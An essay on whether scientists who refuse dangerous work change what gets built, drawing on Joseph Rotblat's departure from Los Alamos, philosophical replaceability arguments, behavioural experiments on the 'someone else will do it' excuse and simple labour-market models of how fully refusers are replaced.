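# Replaceability and refusal: whether researchers who decline to work change what gets built

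## What refusal means and how it could change what is built

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, the Allied program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, because he feared that Germany would get one first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had no bomb program, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan.

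Scientists and engineers who consider refusing dangerous work are usually told that someone else will do it if they don't. Rotblat's case seems to support this, since the bomb was built anyway after he left. But he also spent much of the next half century campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared a Nobel Peace Prize for it, so it would be hasty to conclude that his leaving changed nothing. The usual account of his case also simplifies the facts.

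### Rotblat's departure

In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay, Rotblat traced his doubts to a dinner in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were doing most of the fighting on land. Talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also made Rotblat worry about a postwar arms race. Neither concern was enough to make him leave the project. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, conducted by the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, he dated his decision to leave to October 1944. James Chadwick, his superior in the British team, had just passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

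The authorities made it difficult for Rotblat to leave Los Alamos. The intelligence chief there had a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove the conversations in it because the agents had supplied dates. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed cover story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat also wrote that a box with all his documents vanished on the train to New York. This is doubtful because many of his Los Alamos papers are now in an archive in Cambridge, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers there are inconsistent with some aspects of his account.

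His motives are open to question too. *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, a biography by Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though "no less noble". Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports from a talk by Brown that Rotblat may have been pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit their old chief in Paris, a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his delegation, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool, where his experience with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, would be useful. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, raised a puzzle about the timing, because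 Groves himself became convinced that Germany had no bomb only around the end of November, weeks after the date that Rotblat gave Sherwin.

This doesn't rule out conscience as the reason, but the best-known refusal in the history of physics may have been partly a forced departure. It is hard to see how anyone could now determine how much each contributed.

Rotblat's departure almost certainly did not delay the project. *Manhattan District History*, the official record of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), lists him as one of 21 people on the staff of the British Mission. The laboratory was expanding fast that autumn. Recruiters were bringing in scientists from the project's sites at Chicago and Oak Ridge, and the end of work on one design for a plutonium bomb had freed chemists and physicists for other jobs. The hardest remaining problem was implosion, squeezing a ball of plutonium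 with precisely shaped explosives, and Rotblat told Sherwin that this was not his field. His main job had been counting the gamma rays that accompany fission.

Rotblat had made his larger contribution, and the one hardest to do without, years before he refused. By mid-1941, he and two colleagues in Liverpool had finished the measurements needed to judge whether a bomb was feasible (Finney, 2007, *Joseph Rotblat*). Those results went into the British report that started a serious bomb program.

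Back in Britain he ran the recovery of Liverpool's physics department and, according to Brown's talk, for some years taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic program. After Hiroshima he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics, and in 1950 he took a post at a London teaching hospital. Chadwick had warned that the move would keep him out of the Royal Society, and it did for 45 years. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a public warning about the hydrogen bomb. Two years later he helped organise the first of the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* credits these meetings with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation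 Treaty of 1968. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Did Rotblat's refusal work? It depends on which of three things the question means.

One question is whether the refuser avoided taking part. Rotblat mostly did from December 1944. He took no part in the final months at Los Alamos, but he had already worked on the bomb for nearly a year there and several years in Liverpool, and he never claimed otherwise. Someone who cares above all about not having built a weapon can judge a refusal by this question alone, whatever anyone else then does.

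Another question is whether the employer's project changed. Los Alamos very probably did not finish later, spend more, or build something different because he left.

The last is whether the technology appeared later, or in a different form, anywhere in the world. The answer can differ from what happens to the employer's project. A laboratory may drop a weapon that a rival then builds on the same timetable, or it may carry on while the refusal persuades people elsewhere to leave such work alone. The Manhattan Project began from a belief about a rival. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* describes how the Americans believed until 1942 that they were catching up with a German lead, though Germany gave nuclear research a lower priority that same year after military setbacks.

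The German case also shows that a refusal can appear to cause a change that would have happened anyway. If a physicist in Berlin had resigned on moral grounds in the spring of 1942, the resignation would have looked like a success because the program shrank soon afterwards, even though the war was the cause.

### The terms

Refusal means declining to do a piece of technical work on moral or safety grounds, whether by not joining, stopping, resigning or threatening to resign. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. The definition also covers the physicist I. I. Rabi, who refused to join the project.

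Replaceability is the degree to which someone else does the work that a researcher who refuses would have done. Replacement may be only partial, because the successor may be slower or less able, or may leave another useful job that then goes undone. How replaceable researchers usually are is an empirical question about labour markets, separate from the philosophical question of whether high replaceability excuses those who stay.

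The counterfactual effect of a refusal is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a project finishes in July but would have finished in June had the refuser stayed, the refusal delayed it by one month. Only the actual date is on record, so the other must be inferred, and most disagreement about particular cases is about that inference.

Pugwash shows how hard it is to tell whether a refusal caused what followed it. The conferences began after Rotblat left Los Alamos, but he might well have attended them even if he had stayed until August 1945. Brown dates his resolve to campaign to the bombing of Japan, which also horrified people who had stayed, and Rotblat wrote that he met old Manhattan Project colleagues again at the conferences. However, he might have had less standing there, or less drive, if he had stayed to the end.

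A collective refusal is a refusal by many workers together, or a joint threat of one. Unlike separate resignations, it can exhaust the supply of replacements, and it spreads the risk. Rotblat recalled colleagues who agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a factor, but who would not take an individual stand for fear of harming their careers. A joint refusal might have brought them in. Physicists were so scarce that autumn that, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and his colleague James Conant had to send Los Alamos every scientist whom Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare. Twenty vacancies at once might therefore have made a difference, although one did not. Rotblat could not have organised a joint refusal even if he had wanted to, because he had been ordered to keep quiet about his reasons for leaving. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation,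 which campaigns for disarmament, partly blames the lack of a united front for the government's indifference to the scientists who objected.

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and staying to object from inside "voice". People who leave give up the chance to object from inside, but an objection carries more weight when the objector might really go. Objectors can also be forced out. In 1946 Groves urged the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to remove project staff whose loyalty he doubted. Wellerstein guesses that Groves had in mind people such as Leo Szilard, the physicist who had organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan, and that Rotblat would have been among them had he stayed.

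### What refusal is not

Leo Szilard had helped to start the American atomic bomb program. In 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb, but he did not refuse to work on the program. A petition takes no labour away from the employer, so it can work only by persuasion, and Szilard's did not persuade anyone with the power to decide.

Advising against a project also differs from refusing to work on it, although the same people often do both. An adviser tells those in charge not to build something, but may still help build it if they overrule the advice. When people have both advised and refused, and the project slows down, the cause could be their argument or the loss of their labour, and anyone describing the case has to specify which.

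Withholding results means keeping back knowledge that already exists. After Hiroshima, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send an old paper of his to a researcher at an aircraft company. He admitted that the man could get it elsewhere with enough effort, so he could "only protest pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue in public. His rejection of a 1949 request from General Electric to advise its managers on automation was a refusal in the full sense. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson did both when the military tried to recruit him to work out how best to spread poison gas. He gave up his field and destroyed his unpublished research. The distinction matters for replaceability because a successor can fill an empty post but may need years to rediscover results that were destroyed.

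### Four ways a refusal could matter when someone else takes the job

Even if the employer fills the post, the refusal could have an effect in any of four ways. Each gives a question to ask about every case, from the hydrogen bomb to the AI companies of 2026.

- Did the refusal delay the work? Finding a successor takes time, and so does learning the job. The evidence would be a dated milestone that slipped, with the people in charge blaming the vacancy when it happened. Hawkins and his co-authors supply a model of such evidence, though for a fire: it burned part of the roof of a Los Alamos machine shop in January 1945, and estimates at the time put the loss at no more than a week.

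- Did it raise the cost? An employer may have to pay more, lower its standards, or take people away from other work. Rising pay offers, repeated recruiting drives or a weaker intake, all traceable to the refusal, would show it. Los Alamos had this trouble with its machinists, whose complaints were about living conditions. It paid them an extra $100 a month to live in dormitories without their families, lost a third of the 219 it had recruited in November and December 1944 by January, and went out recruiting again in February.

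- Did it change norms, meaning what people in the field think a decent colleague will and won't do? One would look for later workers who turned down similar work and named the earlier refusal as a reason, or for employers and professional bodies that wrote new limits after it. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg halted his own plan to put the genome of a possibly cancer-causing virus into a common gut bacterium, then called publicly for a pause in such research, and in 1975 some 140 experts met at Asilomar in California to settle guidelines. Rotblat's departure could do nothing of this sort at the time, because hardly anyone knew the reason for it. The story apparently did not become public until his essay appeared, forty years later.

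- Did it lend legitimacy to a change of policy? A minister or legislator who wants to stop a program is in a stronger position if people who could build it have said openly that they will not. Here the evidence would be a speech, hearing or memorandum in which those who made the decision cited the refusal, preferably people who had not already made up their minds.

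## The argument that someone else will do it

A researcher who takes a job on a dangerous technology, and defends it by saying that another person would have taken it, is relying on two factual premises and a moral one:

1. If I turn the job down, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do the work as well as I would, and my refusal will have no other effect.
3. Taking the job can be wrong only if it leads to more harm than turning it down would.

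Therefore it is not wrong for me to take the job.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Premise 2 is false if a refusal delays the work, raises its cost, changes norms or helps change policy. No fact about labour markets could settle premise 3.

Politicians have used the argument on behalf of whole countries. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that Britain could close its defence industry but that the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don't do it somebody else will*). *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives a stronger version from Boris Johnson. As foreign secretary in 2016, he told members of parliament who wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia that other Western countries would fill the gap with fewer scruples. If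 he was right, refusing would make things worse. The paper also quotes Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron. Fastow thought Enron would simply have found another finance chief, but he rejected the moral premise that this excused what he did, saying "but that doesn't excuse it".

### MacAskill's version

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2013), begins with jobs that do good. In his example, Sophie, a graduate, can work for a charity in the developing world, where she would save ten lives a week, or she can earn $150,000 a year elsewhere and give away two-thirds of it. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she doesn't take this one the charity will hire someone else, who might save nine. Her taking the job would then save one extra life a week. If she earns and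 donates instead, nearly all the good her donations do is due to her, because whoever would otherwise have had the lucrative job would probably have given little away.

The result depends heavily on how much of the benefit a replacement would provide, and MacAskill assumed that figure. In the example, it is 90%. He assumes only 50% when he estimates that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. Her donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, which would do 20 times as much good as her own charity work, and the ratio doubles to 40 because half the good from her own work would have happened anyway. He acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than this, but doesn't elaborate.

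He then applied the same reasoning to what he calls morally controversial careers, including jobs in petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer so that she can donate more. Her company's carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, but someone else would have done the job if she hadn't, and there is no reason to expect that person to emit less. Since she cares about the climate, she may even find ways to emit less herself. Nobody ends up worse off and the people her donations reach are better off, so MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people, if well informed, would all ask her to take the job.

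Financial trading is harder for him to defend, because a different trader makes different trades and so harms different people. He argues that taking such a job can still be right if the trader doesn't intend the harm and either does less of it than the replacement would or produces a much greater benefit. A slightly greater benefit isn't enough, so he doesn't think it right, for example, to cause the deaths of 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others.

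MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill challenges anyone who objects to working for a harmful organisation to explain why Schindler nonetheless acted well.

The challenge is fair, but the example gives little support to most people who work on weapons. Schindler spent his earnings on rescuing people and did his job badly on purpose, unlike a physicist who keeps the salary and works as hard as possible.

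The ten-and-nine arithmetic is also less reassuring in a weapons laboratory than in a charity. If employers choose well, the person they hire is better at the job than the next candidate. At the charity, losing the better worker means one fewer life saved each week. At the laboratory, a designer whose replacement would get nine-tenths as much done is responsible for the remaining tenth of the progress on the weapon, and a tenth of a very large harm may still be a lot. MacAskill can plausibly say that Sophie would emit no more carbon dioxide than her replacement, because the emissions are a by-product of her work, whereas the weapon is what the laboratory pays its designers to produce.

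MacAskill does not extend the argument to careers he calls reprehensible, such as those of a hit man, a concentration camp guard or a child trafficker. His practical reasons are that a morally sensitive person could hardly bear such work and that it would discredit the idea of earning money to give away. But he also says that there are strong reasons against these careers that do not depend on consequences. He needs some reason of this kind, because a camp guard is presumably as easy to replace as an engineer. Falk and colleagues recall the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's interviews with doctors who had selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The doctors often said that the machinery would have gone on without them. They may well have been right, but hardly anyone thinks that this excused them. So premise 3 can't be true of every job, and anyone who relies on it for weapons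 research needs to explain why that work is permissible when these other jobs are not.

### George and the chemical weapons job

In a 1973 essay the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons even though opposing them is one of his deepest moral commitments. If he declines, a rival will take the post and pursue the work with far more zeal. Refusing would therefore lead to more weapons, whereas the replacement argument requires only that it make no difference. Williams still thought that George had a strong reason to say no. He objected that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, makes people as responsible for what others would do as for what they do themselves. George's commitments then count only as one more factor to weigh in working out which act has the best results.

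Williams thought integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In a companion case, Jim can save 19 captives by killing one person, who will die anyway if Jim does nothing. Williams conceded that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but he was bothered by how easy utilitarians found the question.

MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but replies that most people choosing a career are not in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against the job on offer, and young people are often still working out what their commitments are. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may recoil from working for an oil company because its employees usually damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving her salary away, integrity requires her to revise her attitude. MacAskill's example is Friedrich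 Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

This argument works against the campaigner, who objected to oil companies only as a means of protecting the climate, but not against someone who is committed to not making weapons, whoever else makes them. That person hasn't made a factual mistake that information about the rival could correct. Most researchers who refuse weapons work on moral grounds seem to be of this kind. Lewis Fry Richardson gave up meteorology rather than help the military spread poison gas, and it is hard to argue that he had not yet formed his commitments.

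So Williams's attack on premise 3 succeeds, but it shows only that George has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on results. We can't tell from the case how much that reason weighs against the prospect of a sufficiently zealous rival taking the job, and the case gives no grounds for expecting fewer chemical weapons if he refuses.

### Harms that many people cause together

Employees of large laboratories often make a slightly different argument, that one person among thousands makes no difference. Jonathan Glover answered this in a 1975 paper on the phrase "it makes no difference whether or not I do it". In his example, a hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly robbed someone of lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could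 notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to as much harm as taking one villager's whole lunch.

That is a good reply to someone who treats a tiny contribution as no contribution. It doesn't answer the replacement argument, because if another bandit had replaced the one who stayed at home, the villagers would have lost the same number of beans. In those cases, Glover looked to side effects, such as the example a refuser sets for others. This challenges premise 2, and whether it succeeds depends on the facts of each case.

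Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describing two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the victim dies, so by premise 3 neither acts wrongly. Parfit thought this absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

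I think this refutes premise 3 as a general principle but leaves room for a narrower version. Both of Parfit's gunmen fired, whereas a candidate who never gets the job has done nothing that could be grouped with the hired researcher's work as a set of harmful acts. Parfit's principle fits the staff of one laboratory much better. If no single resignation would stop a project but fifty together would, the fifty who stay are jointly responsible for its continuing, and none of them can escape that responsibility by pointing out that the other forty-nine would have been enough to keep it going.

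### Forge on weapons research

John Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, argues against weapons research on the grounds that designs outlast the reasons for making them. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union, and in old age was upset to see people using it to kill civilians. Individual rifles wear out, but anyone with the materials and skills can make more. Similarly, Leo Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared a German one, and the resulting project produced the implosion design that is now part of the world's thermonuclear arsenals.

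Forge doesn't think designers can avoid the problem by choosing defensive or precise weapons. An aggressor also needs defences against retaliation, and the accuracy that lets a bomb reliably miss a hospital also lets an attacker reliably hit one. Forge also rejects the excuse that designers only do calculations and never hurt anyone, because he holds that people who knowingly equip others to do unjustified harm act wrongly themselves.

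If that principle holds even when someone else would have provided the means, premise 3 is false. But Forge never argues for this, and a defender of the replacement argument will deny it. He does show how much harm a design can do, since it may be in use for sixty years and its designer can't control who uses it. But if a rival would have produced the same design six months later, the designer's counterfactual effect is to make it available six months earlier, however long it stays in use.

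Forge's objection is stronger against MacAskill's treatment of the arms industry. MacAskill's defence of the financial trader relied on the harm being an unintended side effect, and Forge points out that the purpose of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things. A weapons designer may hope that the weapon will only ever deter, but the designer's position is still much less like the trader's than MacAskill suggests by grouping them together.

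Forge ends with a proposal that bears on premise 1. He proposes that scientists do weapons research only when their country faces an immediate threat of aggression, and that they form a collective to keep the patents, license the weapons until the threat has passed, and then have them destroyed. He admits that this may be utopian, but it would address replacement directly, because an employer couldn't replace a scientist who refuses if the potential replacements belonged to the collective too.

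### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Do people really behave worse when they think that they are replaceable? Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they would let a healthy young mouse die by gassing. Of the 124 who decided alone, each about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of a group's mice would die if even one member took the money. In the groups 58.6% took it, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

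The gap of about 13 percentage points is only just statistically significant, but it probably understates the effect, because a group member who took the money was agreeing to eight deaths instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimated from people's choices and their beliefs about the rest of the group that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. Like George, 17.9% of those who were certain that their refusal would save nothing refused anyway.

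A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations, 58.3% took the money. This rose to 72.1% in another version, where group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Once one person had cancelled the donations, almost everyone after them also took the money.

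*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, tested this argument in an experimental market. Five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. In one version, nobody could trade more than one unit, so abstaining could reduce the total number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so others could make every trade that an abstaining trader turned down. Each of these versions had 100 of the study's 1,022 participants. The share who tried to make the least profitable trades, in which buyer and seller had only cents to share, was 16% when abstaining could reduce the total and 83% when others could take up every trade.

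A few unscrupulous traders could in principle have caused much of this by themselves, since nothing limited how much they traded. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming markets of people who, judging by their earlier choices, valued the donations about as much as the typical participant did. The results were just as bad.

An earlier dispute is a reason for caution about blaming markets themselves. A 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech found that 45.9% of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, compared with 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the effect but attributed it to repetition, because people in the market had decided many times and people deciding alone only once. Repetition can't explain the result Ziegler and colleagues found, because they had people repeat the individual decision as often as the market rounds, and their main comparison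 is between markets with the same number of rounds.

The experiments conflict on whether a moral norm can stop people from using the excuse. The 2017 working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reported that people do not use it where a social norm classes the selfish act as immoral, but do use it where there is no such norm. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. In Ziegler and colleagues' markets, a norm did not stop participants from trading. They rated trading as about equally inappropriate whether or not others could replace them, but still traded when others could replace them.

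Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to resolve this with a survey experiment on 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose, for example, between a cheap flight and a more expensive but cleaner train journey, with real money and carbon offsets at stake for some of them. One group read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, such statements led to more selfish choices, made people think selfishness was more common, and changed how acceptable they thought it was. If these results hold up, a norm depends partly on the excuses it is supposed to restrain.

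I suspect it matters whether anyone is watching. The traders in Amsterdam were anonymous, whereas a physicist's colleagues usually know where the physicist works. That might give professional norms more force than these markets suggest, but none of these experiments tested this on people choosing a job.

### How the belief makes itself true

Suppose ten engineers can each do a job that needs only one. Each would refuse if refusing would stop the work, but would accept if someone else would do it anyway. If they all expect the others to accept, they will all accept, and premise 1 will be true. If the same engineers, with the same consciences, all expect the others to refuse, they will all refuse, and premise 1 will be false.

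Falk and colleagues worked this out for their groups of eight. Let *p* be the chance that the other seven all refuse, and let *c* be the moral weight a person gives to the deaths of the mice, in units of €10. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing brings no money, and the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is therefore at least as good as refusing whenever *c* is at most 1/*p*.

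Someone deciding alone has *p* = 1, and so takes €10 only if the moral cost is €10 or less. If each of the other seven has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and the limit rises to about €21. People whose moral cost is between €10 and €21 would have refused alone but now take the money. That makes it less likely that everyone refuses, which raises the limit again, so people with higher moral costs take the money too. Falk and colleagues call this "moral unraveling". On their estimates, it would continue until almost everyone who weighs consequences took the money, even though the average person put the moral cost of eight dead mice at about €71.

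Accurate information can make this worse. In the charity experiment, people greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, which was about 0.2% given how people chose. When the groups played again, knowing that someone had destroyed the donation the first time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points. Repetition made almost no difference among people deciding alone.

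Ziegler and colleagues tested directly whether the belief causes the behaviour. Before one trade, they told some participants about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and others about a session in which none had. Those who heard the higher number became more active. However, Holzmann (2026), in a doctoral dissertation, found that making consumers replaceable increased the total harm because others stepped in, not because people expected them to.

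Changing what people believe would not have saved many of the mice either. Since 46.0% of people took the money when the decision was theirs alone, the chance that eight people like them would all refuse is under 1%, even with no unraveling, and one willing person is enough to kill every mouse. Someone who refuses a job that any of a thousand people could do can likewise expect to be replaced, whatever the others believe. But a project that needs two hundred specialists from a field of three hundred can't go ahead as planned if half the field refuses.

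## How fully a refuser is replaced

Most refusals fall somewhere between those extremes. When some people who could do a job refuse it, the employer can raise the pay, which may attract others who would have turned the job down at the old wage. The employer may also decide that some posts aren't worth filling at the higher wage. How much work goes undone depends on which response is stronger, and a simple supply-and-demand model gives a formula for it.

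### What happens to wages and jobs

In the model, when the wage rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work rises by *e*%, and the number of workers that employers want falls by *d*%, where *e* is the elasticity of supply and *d* is the elasticity of demand. Suppose that *s*% of the workforce refuses the work at any wage, and that the wage then rises by *w*%.

- Employers now want *dw* per cent fewer workers.
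- The refusal takes away *s* per cent of the supply and the higher wage brings back *ew* per cent, so supply is down by *s* − *ew* per cent.
- The wage stops rising when the two falls are equal, which is when *dw* = *s* − *ew*.

Solving for *w* gives a wage rise of *s* / (*d* + *e*). Employment falls by *d* times as much, or *s* × *d* / (*d* + *e*). Both results are approximations that work well when *s* is fairly small. The table applies them to four cases in which 10% of the workforce refuses, using illustrative elasticities.

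| Workforce | *e* | *d* | Fall in employment | Rise in wages | Share of refusers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 2 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 80% |
| Scarce specialists | 0.5 | 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33% |
| Scarce specialists whom employers can hardly do without | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 83% |
| Scarce specialists in a program that fills every post at any price | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 20% | 100% |

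If 100 people refuse in a field of 1,000 ordinary engineers, the 4% rise in pay brings in about 80 others, so 980 people end up doing the work. Each refusal therefore reduces the workforce by an average of a fifth of a worker. In the specialist field in the second row, few outsiders can switch in however good the pay is, so only about 33 replace the 100 who refuse, and each refusal reduces the workforce by about two-thirds of a worker.

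Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same ratio, *d* / (*d* + *e*), to argue that people who join a field are rarely as replaceable as the slogan suggests. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a longer treatment by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that each person who enters an ordinary labour market adds between zero jobs and one, or half a job if supply and demand respond equally strongly to the wage. By the same calculation, each person who refuses to enter removes between zero jobs and one.

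The figure of a fifth of a worker removed per refusal is an average, as 80,000 Hours explains. Most single refusals change nothing, but if a thousand of them together would change something, then occasionally one must lead an employer to raise pay or drop a post. A refuser can't know beforehand whether their refusal will have that effect, so the average is the right figure to use when deciding.

The formula fails when the wage doesn't balance supply and demand. Some employers have a queue of qualified applicants at the current wage, so the next person in the queue takes the refuser's place, and neither pay nor employment changes. British training places for barristers and doctors work roughly like this, because their number is close to fixed. Other employers would hire anyone good enough but never find as many people as they want. When someone refuses to work for them, they end up with nearly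 one whole worker fewer. A large laboratory could easily be in both positions at once, with hundreds of applicants for each junior post and nobody suitable for a senior one.

Economists have measured few of the elasticities needed to apply this to a real refusal. The estimates that 80,000 Hours collected include a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at a single Norwegian school, and studies of nurses at individual hospitals give widely different results. Weapons physicists and AI researchers may be nothing like teachers or nurses.

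The third row of the table shows why scarcity alone doesn't make a refusal effective. Employers who need very specialised skills can't easily do without them, so *d* is likely to be low as well as *e*. These employers then outbid others for the few people who will come, and the refusal mostly makes the work more expensive. Refusal reduces the amount of work only if the employer will cut posts when wages rise.

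A government running a crash program may not give up any workers. With *d* at zero, employment stays the same and wages rise by *s* / *e*, which is 5% for the ordinary engineers and 20% for the specialists. The refusal then only makes the program more expensive. The program normally has to pay the higher wage to everyone, not only to newcomers, so a 20% rise turns a payroll of $1 billion into one of $1.2 billion. That may matter to a finance ministry in peacetime, but it would hardly have mattered to General Groves in 1944.

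A government willing to pay any wage can still miss a deadline for lack of trained people. If it takes five years to train a specialist, and everyone already trained is either working on the program or refusing, then *e* is close to zero until the first new graduates arrive. As *e* approaches zero, the wage needed to fill the posts grows without limit.

### From workers lost to progress lost

In the table, each replacement does as much work as the refuser would have done. If a replacement does only a fraction *q* of that work, the labour lost, adjusted for ability, is *s* × (1 − *qe* / (*d* + *e*)), where *e* / (*d* + *e*) is the share of refusers replaced. With *q* at 0.9, the figure in MacAskill's charity example, the loss rises from 2% to 2.8% for the ordinary engineers, from 6.7% to 7% for the specialists, and from zero to 1% for the crash program. Ability matters most where the largest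 share of refusers is replaced, because replacements then do more of the work.

Progress usually falls by less than labour does. Researchers duplicate each other's efforts and wait for the same equipment, so doubling a staff rarely doubles its speed. If, for illustration, speed grows with the square root of labour, a 2.8% loss of labour slows a project by about 1.4%, and a 7% loss slows it by about 3.5%. That would delay a three-year project by roughly two weeks in the engineers' case and a little under six weeks in the specialists'. These effects are small for a refusal by one worker in ten, but the replacement excuse holds only if they are zero.

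An average like this can be badly wrong for a particular person. If a bomb project is waiting for plutonium, a physicist whose calculations will be ready long before the plutonium can leave without delaying anything. But if everyone else is waiting for the physicist, each week spent finding and training a successor delays the whole project by a week. And progress no longer depends on labour if an employer can give the missing work to a machine, as AI companies increasingly can with their own AI systems.

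### Several teams that could build the same thing

Even if a refusal stops one team altogether, others may still be able to build the same technology. Suppose *n* other teams could build it and each independently goes ahead with probability *p*. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5, that chance is 50% with one other team and about 3% with five.

Suppose the staff of one team refuse, and that this is certain to stop the team from going ahead. If it was the only team, the chance that anyone builds the technology falls from 50% to zero. If it was one of five, the chance falls from about 97% to 94%. A change in norms that reached all five teams would do much more. If it halved *p* to 25% for each team, the chance that anyone builds the technology would fall from about 97% to 76%. To bring that chance down to 50%, *p* would have to fall to about 13%.

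Stopping one team can delay a result even if other teams keep working on it. Suppose five teams would each take ten years on average, with success equally likely to come at any moment. The first success then comes after two years on average. If one team refuses, the average rises to two and a half years, a delay of six months. If there had been only two teams to begin with, one refusal would have caused an average delay of five years.

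The model understates the effect of refusal if the teams' decisions are linked. A single funding crisis might stop all of them, or a shared professional code might keep people from joining any of them. If all five always decide alike, they count as one team, and the chance that nobody goes ahead is 50% again.

Teams also watch one another, so one team's decision changes the probabilities for the rest. Suppose there are two teams, and the first stops because its staff refuse to work. If the second ignores this, its chance of going ahead stays at 50%. If it was building mainly out of fear of the first, the chance might drop to 20%. If it sees an opening in a market that a strong competitor has just left, the chance might rise to 80%, and the refusal will have achieved very little. The effect of a refusal therefore depends heavily on why the rival is building, and on whether it finds out and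 believes what it hears. Rotblat's departure could not have reassured anyone in Moscow, because he was under orders to hide his reason for leaving.

### Studies of scientists who died or were driven out

Economists have studied what happened after scientists died. Sudden deaths can partly stand in for an experiment economists can't run, in which randomly chosen scientists refuse to work, because such deaths usually have nothing to do with how the work is going. The effects of resignations are harder to isolate because people often resign when a project is already in trouble. A death doesn't persuade anyone that the work was wrong, though, so these studies can measure replacement and lost output but not any effect a refusal might have on norms or policy.

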